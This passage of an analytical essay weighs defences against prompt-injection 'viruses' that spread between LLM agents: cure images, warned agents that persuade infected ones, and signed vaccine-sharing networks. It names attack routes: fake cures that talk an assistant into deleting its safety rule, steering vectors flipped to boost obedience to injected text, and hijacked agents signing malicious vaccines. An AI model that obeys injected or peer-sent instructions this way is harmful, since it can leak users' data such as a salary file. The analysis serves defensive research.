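They also tested an adaptive attacker who obtained the cure, strengthened it into a new infectious image and released it in round 65. The second outbreak peaked well below the first. They argue that the defender has the easier task, since the cure only has to be retrieved ahead of other images, while the attacker's image must do that and also cause harm. That argument holds only after a defending agent has recognised the attack. In its better setting, their detector got 89.1% of cases right. Of all cases, 7.9% were false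 alarms and 3.0% were missed attacks. The share of harmless outputs it flagged must be higher than 7.9%, because the test also included malicious ones.

The cure worked about as well in a population with two different models and two retrieval systems, while the attack did worse. Mixing models and retrieval systems may therefore favour the defender in this setting, because the cure only has to influence the retrieval system, while the attack also has to influence the model.

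All this depends on albums from which the harness picks the closest match. The office assistant's emails don't compete for retrieval in the same way. A cure for the salary email would probably have to be another email that assistants copy to everyone, which is also a virus by Fred Cohen's definition. Unlike Cohen's useful virus, which asked the user before compressing files, the cure enters other people's agents without asking. It can also crowd out their normal conversation. *Cowpox* reports that agents kept choosing the same one or two cure images, which made their chats monotonous.

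### Warned agents that cure infected ones

In *Mind Viruses*, warned agents spread a cure through ordinary conversation by persuading infected agents to delete the payload. The cure could leave some protection behind, as when one cured agent wrote itself rules not to follow SOUL.md blindly and to assume that someone could tamper with its files.

Such cures lower the number of agents that need the warning, because an infected agent that meets a warned one may never reach its remaining contacts. Take p as 0.50 and five contacts again, and suppose that a warned agent cures an infected one in half of their meetings. If 40% of agents have the warning, the infected agent infects

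0.5 × 0.6 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴) ≈ 1.01

others on average. Here 0.6 is the chance that a contact has no warning, and 0.8 is the chance that the infected agent gets through a meeting without being cured. So a little over 40% would be enough instead of 60%. The cure rate is a guess, because the paper reports only that such cures happened in many cases.

This cure is open to misuse because, like the infection, it relies on one agent changing another's instructions by talking to it. A hostile agent could tell the office assistant that its rule about outside recipients is a mind virus and offer to help delete it. The experiments didn't test whether agents can tell a real cure from a fake one. Preventing the assistant from editing its own rules would protect it from fake cures and also reduce its need for real ones.

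### Sharing vaccines between agents

Shen and colleagues propose a formal system in which an agent that develops a vaccine sends it to its peers. The message contains the vaccine's settings, a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the attack pattern, the version, an expiry date and a cryptographic signature tied to the sender's hardware. Each recipient checks the signature before loading the vaccine, and the harness then checks how well the vaccine works.

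If this worked, an attack on one agent could help protect thousands of others within hours. Attackers would have less time to reuse a successful payload, and a small company could protect its assistant by learning from attacks that larger companies had already seen.

A signature shows who sent a vaccine and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the vaccine is safe. The hardware check also proves that the sender is running its approved software, but a hijacked agent usually is too, because a runtime attack can work through the context window alone. An infected agent could therefore sign a malicious vaccine with a valid key. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that peers might distribute malicious vaccines, and that protecting agents individually would not prevent this.

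The recipient would find it hard to spot the problem by inspecting a steering vector or a LoRA adapter, because each is a long list of numbers. Adding Russinovich's steering vector instead of subtracting it made models more obedient to injected text, so an attacker could reverse a working vaccine's effect by flipping its sign. A vaccine written in words is easier to read, but it is also a prompt injection with a valid signature, because it is text from another agent that the recipient has agreed in advance to obey.

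Judged by the threshold, the vaccine network is the best possible route for an attacker. The network is useful only if nearly every agent accepts each vaccine and receives it quickly, so p is close to 1 and k is very large. With an ordinary payload, the attacker has to persuade each agent the payload reaches.

Honest mistakes would spread as well. A vaccine that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless actions is a nuisance in one agent, but the network would distribute the same fault to every agent on the same day. If an attacker tricked one agent into writing an overly broad rule, the network could distribute that rule to the rest.

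The expiry date limits how long a bad vaccine can last, but it also removes good ones. Vaccines sent out together will expire together unless someone renews them, leaving the agents that had them susceptible all at once.

Software suppliers already distribute protection through a trusted channel when they send out updates, as OpenAI did for all Atlas users. An attacker who took over a supplier could do great harm, but there is only one sender to guard, and it can test each update before release. Letting every agent publish vaccines gives up both advantages. As a compromise, agents could report attacks to a central team that writes and tests the vaccines.

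Recipients could protect themselves further by testing each vaccine on their own attacks and harmless tasks before loading it, and by giving it to a few agents first. The harness could also accept only shared rules that add restrictions. A malicious rule could then still stop the office assistant from answering its suppliers, but it couldn't allow the assistant to send out the salary file.
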